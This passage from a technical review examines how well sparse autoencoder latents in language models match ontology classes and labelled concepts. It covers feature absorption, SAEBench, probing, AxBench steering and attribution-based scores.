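Researchers can use precision and recall to check whether a latent fires on one ontology class and no other. They can also check whether the latents reproduce the relations in the ontology. Two classes with the same meaning should activate the same latents, and a latent for a specific class should fire only when the latent for the general class above it also fires. Published tests give weak support for the first relation, and SAEs often violate the second.

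### Matching classes in different languages

*Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde, 2025) tested the first relation using data from the 2024 Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative, which evaluates programs that match classes across ontologies. The data contain 16 ontologies about organising conferences, with 867 classes in total. A reference list gives 174 matching pairs, such as the "Author" classes in two different ontologies.

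The researchers turned each class into a short and a long English text. The long text for one "Author" class begins "Author is a SubClassOf some writes Contribution". They machine-translated the texts into French and Chinese, ran them through Gemma 2 2B, and applied Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents and an L0 between 13 and 23.

They then averaged the English activations with the French ones and, separately, with the Chinese ones. They gave each latent that fired in both languages the mean of its two activations and dropped any that fired in only one. They hoped this would remove latents for grammar and spelling and keep latents for meaning. For the "Author" class, one latent had activations of 79.7 in English and 44.5 in Chinese, for a mean of 62.1. Only 3 of the 11 latents active in English were kept.

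Finally, they computed the cosine similarity between the activations of each pair of classes and correlated it with the reference list, counting a match as 1 and a non-match as 0. Matches are very rare among the roughly 95,000 possible pairs, so they randomly sampled as many non-matching pairs as there were matches. The table shows the average correlations.

| Text | English only | English and French | English and Chinese |
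|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Long | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Averaging clearly helped in three of the four cases. If the similarities in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a correlation of 0.09 would mean that a matching pair is more similar than a non-matching one about 55% of the time. A correlation of 0.39 would raise this to about 73%, which is still far too low for finding matches. Under the same assumption, accepting every pair above a cut-off halfway between the two group averages would yield about 116 of the 174 true matches, along with almost 32,000 false ones.

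The gain may not come from isolating meaning. French can use "participant" for both "attendee" and "participant", so translation could make two texts more alike before Gemma reads them. O'Reilly and colleagues give no results for French or Chinese alone and did not try averaging an English text with an English paraphrase. They also did not compare the method with simply matching class names, which would have found the two "Author" classes.

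The labels of the surviving latents are another reason for doubt. For the "Author" class, the automatic explanations mention the token "Sant", numerical outputs and the token "N", none of which is obviously related to authors. Explanations can be wrong, but the experiment did not identify any latent that represents a class.

The dataset is also small, at 348 pairs. The 95% interval around a correlation is therefore roughly ±0.1, so the rise from 0.09 to 0.39 is unlikely to be chance, while the rise from 0.18 to 0.20 is too small to distinguish from chance. Because all the pairs come from a single domain, a shared topic cannot explain why matching pairs are more similar than the others. But that domain, conference organisation, involves mostly common words such as "author" and "paper", so the results cannot show how well the method works for rarer concepts, or how many of Gemma's concepts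 have a latent.

### Changing the class and keeping the other facts

Similar activations do not show that the subject model uses a latent to answer a question about a class. *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl, 2026) tests whether it does on two tasks. In entity typing, the model names the class of a thing, such as "city" for Amsterdam. In subsumption, it names the more general class above a given class. The questions cover about 1,100 subjects per task, with classes from Wikidata, WordNet and schema.org. Qwen3-8B answered 94.7% of the typing questions and 93.0% of the subsumption questions correctly, and the researchers kept only questions it could answer.

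They then swapped part of the model's activation for one subject with the same part for another. Suppose they replace part of the activation for Amsterdam with the same part for Australia. If that part represents only the class, the model should now complete "Amsterdam is an instance of" with "country" but still place Amsterdam in the Netherlands.

They compared SAE latents with two other ways of choosing what to exchange: a mask that selects individual entries of the activation vector, and a subspace spanned by learned directions. They also trained a version of each to preserve the other facts. The table shows success rates for Qwen3-8B on subjects held out from training, at the best single layer.

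| Method | Typing: class changes | Typing: other facts stay | Subsumption: class changes | Subsumption: other facts stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Mask | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Mask, trained to preserve | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Subspace | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Subspace, trained to preserve | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

On both tasks, SAE latents had the lowest average of the two rates, but on subsumption they changed the class more often than any other method. The chosen latents evidently carried information about both the class and other facts.

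This is weak evidence against SAEs in general. Zhang and colleagues tested no public SAEs, only small ReLU SAEs that they trained on activations from the benchmark's own prompts, with at most 16,384 latents for Qwen3-8B. They used a classifier to choose which latents to exchange, whereas they trained the other methods directly to change the model's answer. The SAE's reconstruction also replaced the whole activation vector, so its errors could damage other facts even if the researchers had exchanged the right latents. The mask and subspace methods leave the rest of the vector unchanged.

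The test also assumes that an entity's class is separate from other facts about it, as it is in an ontology. A language model need not store them separately. Much of the information that represents Amsterdam as a city may also represent which country it is in. If so, no method could change one of these facts and fully preserve the other.

### When the ontology becomes the training target

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, did not search for latents that match an ontology. They trained latents to match one. Their ontology is a list of six relations: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,000 invented biographies and on questions about them, then froze it and trained an SAE with 100,000 ordinary latents and six reserved ones. After an initial phase of ordinary training, they used the loss

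L = L_SAE + λ₁ L_bind + λ₂ L_sep + λ₃ L_answer

L_SAE is the usual loss for reconstruction and sparsity. L_bind is low if the strongest reserved latent is the one assigned to the relation in the question. L_sep penalizes correlation between reserved and ordinary latents, and L_answer trains a small separate network to predict the answer from the reserved latents alone.

At layer 6, the correct reserved latent was the strongest for every training question. The loss rewards exactly this result, so the perfect score shows only that the activations contain enough information to tell six kinds of question apart, which an ordinary classifier could also have shown. An SAE trained without labels might not find these relations.

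The results on new questions, which used two wordings held out from training, are more informative. The correct latent was strongest in 91.2% of cases at layer 6 and 16.5% at layer 0, where guessing among six options would do about as well. Labels therefore cannot create a match that holds for new wordings if the activations lack the information.

Yang and colleagues also added the direction of one relation's latent while GPT-2 answered a question about another. For example, GPT-2 gave a person's birth date when asked where that person went to college. At layer 6, such swaps succeeded 54% of the time at strength 1, 85% at strength 2 and 23% at strength 10. The loss did not train GPT-2's answers to change this way, so the swaps are good evidence that the latents affect those answers. But GPT-2 had just been trained on these six kinds of question, so the list of relations was certain to fit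 it, whereas a list drawn up for a model trained on ordinary text might not fit that model.

One comparison makes ordinary SAEs look worse than they may be. Yang and colleagues calculate the effective number of latents that represent a relation c as

N(c) = exp(−Σ B log B)

where B is each latent's share of the total activation on questions about c. They found values near 1 for AlignSAE and in the hundreds or thousands for an ordinary SAE. Suppose that an ordinary SAE has one perfect latent for birth city, and that 99 equally strong latents for the person's name and other parts of the question fire as well. N is then 100, even though birth city has a latent of its own. The binding loss also favours strong activations in the correct reserved latent, which by itself pushes N down.

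### If "tennis racket" fires, "tennis" should fire too

AlignSAE's six relations are all on one level, whereas most ontologies arrange classes from general to specific. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, call the general latent the parent and the specific one the child. In their example, "tennis" is the parent of "tennis racket". Every input that activates the child should also activate the parent, so this probability should be close to 1:

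P(parent active | child active) = inputs on which both fire / inputs on which the child fires

If "tennis racket" fires on 50 texts and "tennis" fires on 45 of them, the probability that "tennis" fires when "tennis racket" does is 0.90. If "tennis" fires on 500 texts in all, "tennis racket" fires on only 9% of those, as expected for a more specific concept.

A high value is not sufficient, because a latent that fires on every text would count as a parent of all the others. A high value also does not show that the child is a kind of the parent. A sensible hierarchy of latents can therefore disagree with a sensible ontology. For example, the hierarchy could place tennis rackets under tennis, while an ontology based on "is a kind of" would list them under sports equipment.

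An SAE's design can also guarantee a value of 1 for the probability that a general latent is active when one of its specific latents is. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) proposed a hierarchical SAE in which each general latent has its own small SAE. This small SAE has 16 or 64 specific latents and runs only when the general latent is active. They trained the hierarchical SAE on Gemma 2 2B's activations for Wikipedia articles in several languages. One general latent fires on words for marriage, including the Hindi "Shaadi", and has specific latents for divorce and engagement. These examples are encouraging, but the probability is not evidence of quality, because a specific latent with no coherent meaning would also score 1.

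### Why "starts with S" is silent on "short"

In ordinary SAEs, absorption often breaks the link between child and parent. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this failure using the first letters of words, which are always known. They prompted Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of a word and trained a linear classifier for each letter on the activations at that word. For each classifier, they then found the Gemma Scope latent with the closest direction.

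At layer 3, one latent seemed to represent "starts with S" and had an F1 of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the classifier detected the S and Gemma could output the correct letter. A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its alignment with the classifier's direction was about a fifth of the "starts with S" latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation vector.

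Deleting the "short" latent's contribution affected Gemma's answer far more than deleting any other latent's. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction and repeated the deletion, it no longer had a significant effect. The "short" latent had therefore absorbed the first-letter information.

Training for sparsity favors this arrangement, as it does the combined latent for "red triangle". Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1. The table compares an SAE that keeps them separate with one that has absorbed the first into the second.

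| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the general latent | starts with S | starts with S |
| Direction of the specific latent | short | short + starts with S |
| Activations on "sand" (general, specific) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Activations on "short" (general, specific) | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Reconstruction | exact | exact |

Absorption saves one active latent on "short" at no cost to reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues proved the result for every degree of absorption δ between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The expected sum of the two activations is

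p_both (2 − δ) + p_general

where p_both is the share of inputs with both features and p_general is the share with only the general one. The sum falls steadily as δ rises, and the reconstruction stays exact. If 5% of inputs have both features and 20% have only the general one, complete absorption lowers the sum from 0.30 to 0.25.

In this proof, the specific latent's decoder column grows longer as absorption increases. Many SAEs fix each column's length at 1, so the latent must have an activation of √2 to compensate. The sum is then about 0.27, still lower than without absorption. A small SAE trained on synthetic data behaved as the proof predicts. It recovered four features perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one of them occurred only with another.

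To measure absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues look for words that the classifier gets right but on which none of the letter's main latents fires. They count a case as absorption if one other latent points slightly in the classifier's direction and affects Gemma's answer clearly more than any other latent does. They found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser SAEs. SAEBench now uses a similar measure to compare architectures.

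The measured absorption rate is probably too low, because it misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed information or the main latent fires weakly. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to a later token.

### Seven requirements, tested on images

Grandien and colleagues argue that the probability of the parent given the child is only one of seven properties a good hierarchy should have.

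| Requirement | In the tennis example |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | People can understand each latent |
| Hierarchical abstractness | "Tennis" is more general than "tennis racket" |
| Sibling similarity | The children of "tennis" are related to one another |
| Activation implication | "Tennis" fires whenever "tennis racket" does |
| Activation dominance | "Tennis" usually fires at least as strongly as "tennis racket" |
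| Frequent refinement | "Tennis" usually fires together with at least one child |
| Conditional correlation | "Tennis" fires more strongly when its children do |

The experiments tested six types of SAE on images only, so the results may not hold for text. For every type except the hierarchical SAE, the researchers built the hierarchy by linking two latents if a version of the conditional probability, weighted by the child's activation, reached 0.9. High scores on activation implication are therefore largely a result of how the pairs were chosen, and scores on the other requirements are more informative.

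About a third of the latents in a TopK SAE trained on embeddings from CLIP, a model that links images with text, entered the hierarchy. Parents were mostly more general than their children, and siblings were similar. But the activation strengths of parents and children were often inconsistent, and parents rarely fired together with a child. Grandien and colleagues attribute this partly to "soft absorption", in which a parent still fires, but more weakly as its child fires more strongly. Chanin and colleagues saw a similar effect in synthetic data, where a parent's activation fell from 1.00 to 0.22 when the child's feature was also present.

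The hierarchical SAE had consistent firing by design, but many of its child latents had no clear meaning. Children were also usually more general than their parents according to the automatic measure, which treats a latent as specific if the images that activate it are alike. The measure seems reasonable because it correctly ordered 94% of parent-child pairs in the known hierarchy of ImageNet, a large labelled image collection. The result shows why a few clear examples are not enough, though it does not refute Muchane and colleagues' examples from text.

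### Missing concepts and different divisions

As with the protein annotations, a latent can go unmatched because the ontology lacks a concept that the subject model has. In one SAE trained on CLIP, Grandien and colleagues found a parent latent for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. CLIP learned from images paired with text, and all three are associated with the word "pool". An ontology of physical things would have no class containing all three, so an evaluator would count the latent as incoherent or unmatched, even though it accurately reflects how CLIP groups images.

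An ontology can also divide concepts more coarsely or more finely than the latents do. At layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Suppose a test contains 60 words of the first kind and 40 of the second, and each latent detects its own kind perfectly. The table shows their scores against the single class "starts with L".

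| Latent | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase "l" | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Capital "L" | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Either of the two | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The low scores come entirely from the choice of class. People also make these choices differently, which is why programs that align ontologies exist. The 16 conference ontologies describe the same small domain with different sets of classes, so an SAE could match one well and another badly.

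Absorption also produces high precision and low recall, so these two measures cannot distinguish it from a difference in how finely the classes are divided. Looking at which examples the latent misses can help. A latent that misses every capital "L" follows a rule that a person could state and use, whereas "starts with S, except for 'short'" looks arbitrary. Chanin and colleagues automate part of this check by adding latents to a classifier one at a time and treating two latents as parts of a divided concept if the second raises F1 by more than 0.03.

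An evaluator could apply the same approach to an ontology and let a few latents together represent one class. The number of latents per class has to stay small, because otherwise an SAE with a latent for every word could reproduce any class of words, including one the subject model does not use.

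## Benchmarks of labelled concepts: SAEBench, sparse probing and AxBench

Benchmarks cover fewer concepts than ontologies but include many more labelled texts. They provide thousands of labelled examples for concepts such as a person's profession or the language of a text. Researchers use them to test whether an SAE's latents help someone detect a concept or change what the subject model does with it.

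The SAEs with the best reconstructions do not score highest on most of these tests. An ordinary classifier usually detects a concept at least as well as one built on latents. Latents also did poorly at steering (changing a model's output by changing its activations), but a later study got much better results by using labelled data to choose the latents.

### What SAEBench measures

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared over 200 SAEs on eight metrics in *SAEBench*. They trained seven types: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka and P-anneal, whose sparsity penalty changes shape during training. Each type came in three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target L0 values between 20 and 640, on one layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. All the SAEs were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, which removes several of the differences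 that made earlier comparisons hard to interpret.

Two metrics need no labelled concepts. Loss recovered, Gao and colleagues' fidelity score, measures how well an SAE preserves the subject model's predictions. For automated interpretability, GPT-4o-mini explains 1,000 latents per SAE, then predicts from each explanation which of 14 passages activate the latent. Ten of the 14 are random, so a judge that always answered "no" would be correct about 71% of the time.

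The other six use labels:

- Sparse probing fits a simple classifier to the few latents that best separate two groups of labelled texts. High accuracy means that those latents carry the concept.
- Absorption uses the first-letter task of Chanin and colleagues, but measures a share instead of counting cases. If the "starts with S" latents supply a quarter of the S direction that the SAE assigns to "short", and other latents supply the rest, the absorption for that word is 0.75.
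- RAVEL tests whether latents can change one fact and leave others alone. A trained mask selects latent values to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris", after which the subject model should place Paris in Japan but still name French as its language. The score averages success at the change and success at preserving the other facts.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse female, so it learns gender along with profession. Researchers delete the latents most closely tied to gender and test whether the classifier gets better at telling the professions apart when gender no longer gives them away.
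- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains one classifier per class, such as "dentist" or "architect", and deletes the latents most relevant to one class at a time. A good SAE loses accuracy on that class only.
- Unlearning tries to make the subject model forget hazardous biology. Researchers pick latents that fire often on biology texts and rarely on Wikipedia, and force them to a negative value whenever they fire. The score depends on how far accuracy on biology questions falls while accuracy on unrelated subjects stays above 99%.

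SCR and TPP both end in a subtraction. The SCR score is

(accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) / (ideal accuracy − accuracy before)

where the ideal comes from a classifier trained directly on profession. If deleting 20 gender latents raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.74 and the ideal is 0.95, the score is 0.14/0.35 = 0.40. For TPP, suppose that deleting the "dentist" latents costs the "dentist" classifier 20 percentage points and the others an average of 3. The difference, 0.17, is that class's contribution to the score.

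These two metrics measure how changing latents affects separate classifiers that read the activations. Only RAVEL and unlearning test whether changing latents affects the subject model's own answers.

### Sparse probing on product reviews

SAEBench has 35 yes-or-no probing tasks from five datasets on professions, product reviews, human languages, programming languages and news topics. One task is to decide whether a review is positive. The SAE produces activations for every token, so the first step is to average each latent's activations over the review. A latent with an activation of 18 on two tokens of a 40-token review, and zero on the rest, has an average of 0.9.

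The next step is to compare the positive and negative reviews in the training set, which has 4,000 texts. The table shows invented averages for three latents.

| Latent | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Complaint | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Kitchen goods | 1.60 | 1.55 | 0.05 |

With k = 1, the probe uses only the latent with the largest difference, "praise". Logistic regression turns its activation into a probability, and the probe predicts "yes" if that probability is above a cut-off, say 0.5. If 400 of 500 positive test reviews are above the cut-off and 450 of 500 negative ones are below it, the accuracy is 850/1,000, or 0.85.

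With k = 2, the probe also uses the "complaint" latent. Suppose a sarcastic review has 0.6 on "praise" and 0.8 on "complaint". The k = 1 probe classifies it as positive. The k = 2 probe might compute 5 × praise − 4 × complaint − 0.8 = −1.0 and classify it as negative. A large gain from k = 1 to k = 2 suggests that the SAE has spread the concept over several latents. Karvonen and colleagues therefore concentrate on k = 1, where a single latent has to represent the concept.

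At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, probes that read single entries of the activation vector had an accuracy of 0.65. Probes on the latents of every SAE did significantly better, so the latents isolate these concepts better than the model's own coordinates do. But the SAEs' scores fell in a narrow range, which makes sparse probing a poor way to choose between designs.

### How the architectures rank

The table summarises the results for the widest SAEs on Gemma 2 2B at an L0 between about 40 and 200, the range most researchers use. The last column gives the usual effect of making an SAE wider.

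| Metric | Best | Weakest | Greater width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | BatchTopK | ReLU | Better |
| Automated interpretability | No clear leader | – | Better |
| Sparse probing | Matryoshka, narrowly | – | Little change |
| Absorption | Matryoshka | ReLU | Worse |
| RAVEL | Matryoshka | ReLU | – |
| SCR | Matryoshka | ReLU | Worse, except Matryoshka |
| TPP | Matryoshka | ReLU | Worse |
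| Unlearning | No clear leader | – | – |

SAEs that reconstructed better often did not score better on other metrics. At an L0 below 100, the ranking on loss recovered, from best to worst, was BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. Matryoshka ranked fifth but led on absorption and SCR, where Karvonen and colleagues put its margin at 30–40%. P-anneal reconstructed less well than Gated but had less absorption. ReLU ranked last on reconstruction but produced the best single-latent probes of all at an L0 above 200.

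Matryoshka SAEs' SCR scores also generally rose as the SAE grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while most other designs' scores fell. The decline persisted when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of deleted latents from 5 to 500, so it doesn't seem to occur just because deleting 20 latents removes a smaller part of a larger SAE. They suspect that wider SAEs split concepts into fragments, which Matryoshka's nested dictionaries discourage. They say that only Matryoshka improves with width, which is slightly too strong, since their own breakdown also shows ReLU improving on SCR, from a much lower level.

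Matryoshka's lead often disappeared at an L0 above 200, and on Pythia-160M it had no advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the Pythia result to the smaller model's weaker representations of professions and demographics. If they are right, labelled tests of this kind can compare SAEs only on subject models that represent the labelled concepts well.

No value of L0 suited every test. Automated interpretability scores were better at low values, while RAVEL and TPP scores were better above 400. Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise. They do not combine the eight metrics into one score because the weights would be arbitrary.

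### A reversed finding about ReLU

In the trial version of SAEBench that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) published in December 2024, ReLU SAEs appeared to have less absorption than other designs. The researchers then retrained the ReLU SAEs with a newer method, which Anthropic had published in April 2024, and the retrained SAEs had the most absorption of any design. After inspecting the old SAEs, the researchers concluded that a high share of dead latents had probably caused the earlier result.

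Dead latents can lower absorption because absorption requires specialised latents. If 80% of an SAE's 65,000 latents are dead, only 13,000 work, which is fewer than in an SAE with 16,000 working latents. Narrower SAEs tend to have less absorption, so the larger SAE would score well because most of its latents are dead. An absorption score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of working latents.

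Part of the reversal may come from a change in the measure rather than from better training. The trial version counted a word only if the main latents failed to identify its letter and another latent supplied at least 40% of the letter's direction. The 2025 version also counts partial absorption and absorption shared among several latents.

### Latents against ordinary classifiers

SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with one another. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) asked whether someone who needs a classifier should use an SAE. They collected 113 binary classification datasets, on subjects from grammar to the boroughs of New York, and trained classifiers on Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text.

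The SAE probes were logistic regressions on 16 or 128 Gemma Scope latents. The alternatives used the full activation vector and included ordinary logistic regression, nearest neighbours, decision trees and small neural networks. The measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

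An ordinary logistic regression can learn any direction in the activations, including the direction of any latent. With plenty of good data, it has little reason to lose. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE probes to help when data were poor, because a choice among a few meaningful latents leaves less room to fit accidents in the training set. They tested this under several conditions:

| Condition | What they varied | Result |
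|---|---|---|
| Ample data | Up to 1,024 training examples | Slight loss from adding SAE probes |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | SAE probe worse on average |
| Shifted data | Eight test sets that differ from the training data | SAE probe often worse |

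In the first three conditions, they simulated a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They then measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the result on new data. With ample data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have dropped slightly. In the last two conditions, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because validation data cannot guide the choice when their labels are wrong or the test data differ from them.

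The shifted data exposed a failure that testing only in English would have missed. A single latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. The latent did not fire on the French phrase at all, so it represented the English expression and not the room.

Some apparent advantages of SAEs shrank or disappeared when Kantamneni and colleagues improved the baseline. A latent that separated human writing from ChatGPT's fired mostly on punctuation, which led them to notice that the ChatGPT texts usually ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They could have found the same flaw in the dataset by looking at which tokens most activated a logistic regression. An earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for SAE probes that combine activations from the whole text. When Kantamneni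 and colleagues tried this, their SAE probes beat the baseline on 19.6% of datasets instead of 2.2%, but on only 8.7% once the baseline also used every token.

The case most favourable to SAEs involved CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, including many labelled grammatical. Three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority answer differed from the label for 25% of them. On that 25%, the latent matched the majority answer more often than a logistic regression did. But it didn't match more often overall, so it must have matched less often on the other 75%.

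These results are better evidence of how useful latents are than of whether they represent concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even a model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage. Their baselines also learned each concept from labels, whereas the SAE learned its latents without any. They compared eight SAE designs, including two versions of ReLU, and newer designs did slightly better, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

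### Supervised dictionaries as a yardstick

A classifier trained on labels shows how well a concept can be detected, but it does not provide a set of directions to compare with an SAE's. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) built such a set for one well-studied task in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. In this task, GPT-2 small should continue a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Three attributes describe each prompt: the name that is the answer, the name that is repeated, and which of the two comes first.

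The direction for each value of an attribute is a difference of averages:

u(answer = Mary) = average activation when the answer is Mary − average activation over all prompts

Adding the directions for a prompt's three attributes to the overall average approximates the prompt's activation. To change the answer from Mary to John, the researchers subtract Mary's direction and add John's. Suppose one entry of the activation averages 2.0 over all prompts, 2.6 when the answer is Mary and 1.7 when it is John. That entry is then 0.6 in Mary's direction and −0.3 in John's, so the edit lowers it by 0.9 in the activation.

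An edit counts as correct if GPT-2 predicts the same next word as it does with the real activation from a prompt about John. Makelov and colleagues let an SAE remove one latent and add another, and do not require its latents to match the supervised directions. They also measure how much of the activation the edit replaces. Without this check, an SAE with one latent for every combination of names and positions could pass by replacing the whole activation, even though it did not represent any name or position separately.

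ReLU SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionary, while Gated SAEs and especially TopK SAEs came close to it. Gated and TopK SAEs did best when the researchers chose latents by how close each latent brought the activation to its target, regardless of what it seemed to mean. Results were weaker when they chose latents by F1 score against the names. The latents that best control the model are therefore not always the ones that best match a human label.

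The good results came from SAEs trained only on sentences of this kind. The TopK SAE also used three latents per activation, matching the number of attributes, which gave it some of the supervised dictionary's advantages. ReLU SAEs trained on general web text did worse than those trained on the task. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the attributes themselves. They relied on earlier work that had traced how GPT-2 solves the task, and such work does not exist for most of what a language model does.

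### Steering on AxBench

*AxBench* (2025) tests control over ordinary writing. The subject model answers an everyday instruction while something pushes it towards a concept, such as baseball. A language model gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall rating is the harmonic mean:

rating = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

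A zero on any part makes the whole rating zero. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives examples from its own experiments. A model steered with an "alcohol" latent translated "good evening" into French correctly, then added a warning to drink responsibly. The response scored 1 for fluency and 2 for each of the other parts, which gives 1.5. A model steered with a "China" latent responded to a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That response got full marks for the concept but zero overall, because it didn't answer the question.

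SAEs did worse on AxBench than a set of simple baselines. Telling the model in a prompt to include the concept worked much better than any method that changed its internals, including LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting has an advantage because developers train such models to follow instructions. That does not explain why latents also did worse than other methods.

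AxBench took its latents and their automatic labels from Neuronpedia. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that the automatic labels were the problem and used human labels instead. They ran Gemma 2 9B on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which a latent fired. If the share exceeded a threshold, they counted the latent as predicting the tag.

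They scored each pair of latent and tag with a calibrated F1:

F1ᶜ = 2TP / (2TP + w FP + FN), with w = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of hits, false alarms and misses, and π is the share of posts with the tag. Calibrated F1 estimates what F1 would be if the tag applied to a share π₀ of posts, so that scores for rare and common tags can be compared. Jørgensen and Hansen set π₀ to 0.001. For a tag on 100 of 10,000 posts, w is about 10. A latent that fires on 60 of those posts and on 5 others has an ordinary F1 of 0.73 but a calibrated F1 of 0.57. The formula therefore favours latents that rarely fire on the wrong topic.

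They kept tags with at least 50 posts, removed latents that seemed to have little effect on the output, and took the 50 best pairs. To steer, they fixed the chosen latent at a high activation on every token and tuned that activation separately for each latent, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all latents.

### Were the latents or their labels at fault?

With these choices, latents from several forums steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA reference, though not as well as prompting. On the concept rating alone, the gap between latents and prompts mostly closed. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random latents and their Neuronpedia labels, the results were about as poor as AxBench had reported, so something about the new selection caused the improvement.

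Wrong labels probably explain some of it. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic explanation was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone who judged that latent by whether it made a model write about researchers would have failed it unfairly.

But the new labels are not the whole explanation. When Jørgensen and Hansen gave their selected latents the original Neuronpedia labels, the latents still steered better than random ones with labels from the same source. The selected latents must have been better for steering, or had more accurate original labels, or both.

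The reply is therefore a defence of some latents, not of SAEs in general. Fifty pairs from each of 11 forums cover at most 550 latents in a layer, or about 0.4% of the latents in an SAE with 131,000. Jørgensen and Hansen also began with tags that at least one latent matched well. A user who needs to steer towards a particular concept may find no latent that matches it.

The comparison with LoRA is also indirect, because the LoRA figure comes from AxBench's own concepts, while the latents were tested on forum tags. Prompting, too, scored higher on the tags than on AxBench's concepts, possibly because a tag like "baseball" is easier to follow than a long, automatically generated explanation, and LoRA might have improved in the same way. The method also did not work well with every SAE, since Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with published TopK latents.

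Some of the steering scores are doubtful. When steered with a "training" latent, Gemma tried to draw a house out of the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth, but the judge gave the output zero for the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen found several such cases, though a small trial with Danish students gave no clear evidence that the judge was biased against any one method.

### Does a score that finds a latent predict its effect?

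Jørgensen and Hansen were surprised that steering worked about as well when they chose latents only by when they fired, without checking their output. In general, choosing latents this way does not guarantee that steering will work. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that scores based on how activations vary with a behaviour, including correlations, differences in averages and probe coefficients, usually cannot determine what an intervention will do.

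Suppose, for example, that an activation has two entries that are equal on every natural text, and the model's output depends only on the second. The first entry correlates perfectly with the output, so a regression on it predicts that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1, but the real effect is zero. Natural text can't reveal this error, because the two entries differ only when someone intervenes on the activation.

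Guo and colleagues recommend computing the effect from the model's gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each entry of the activation changes:

α = average over prompts of (edit · gradient)

The edit is the change that the intervention makes to the activation. The difference between this value, called the attribution, and a linear probe's prediction has three parts. The first comes from fitting a straight line to a curved response. The second, as in the example, comes from differences between what the probe measures and what the intervention changes. The third arises when the edit is largest on the prompts where the model is most or least sensitive to it.

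They tested both predictions on four subject models and 11 tasks, such as naming a country's language. The first column of figures compares the attribution with the probe coefficient, which is the probe's prediction for a steering edit of size 1. The other two columns show how often each method correctly predicted whether deleting a latent would raise or lower the right answer's score.

| Subject model | Attribution / probe coefficient (median) | Correct direction, gradient | Correct direction, probe |
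|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

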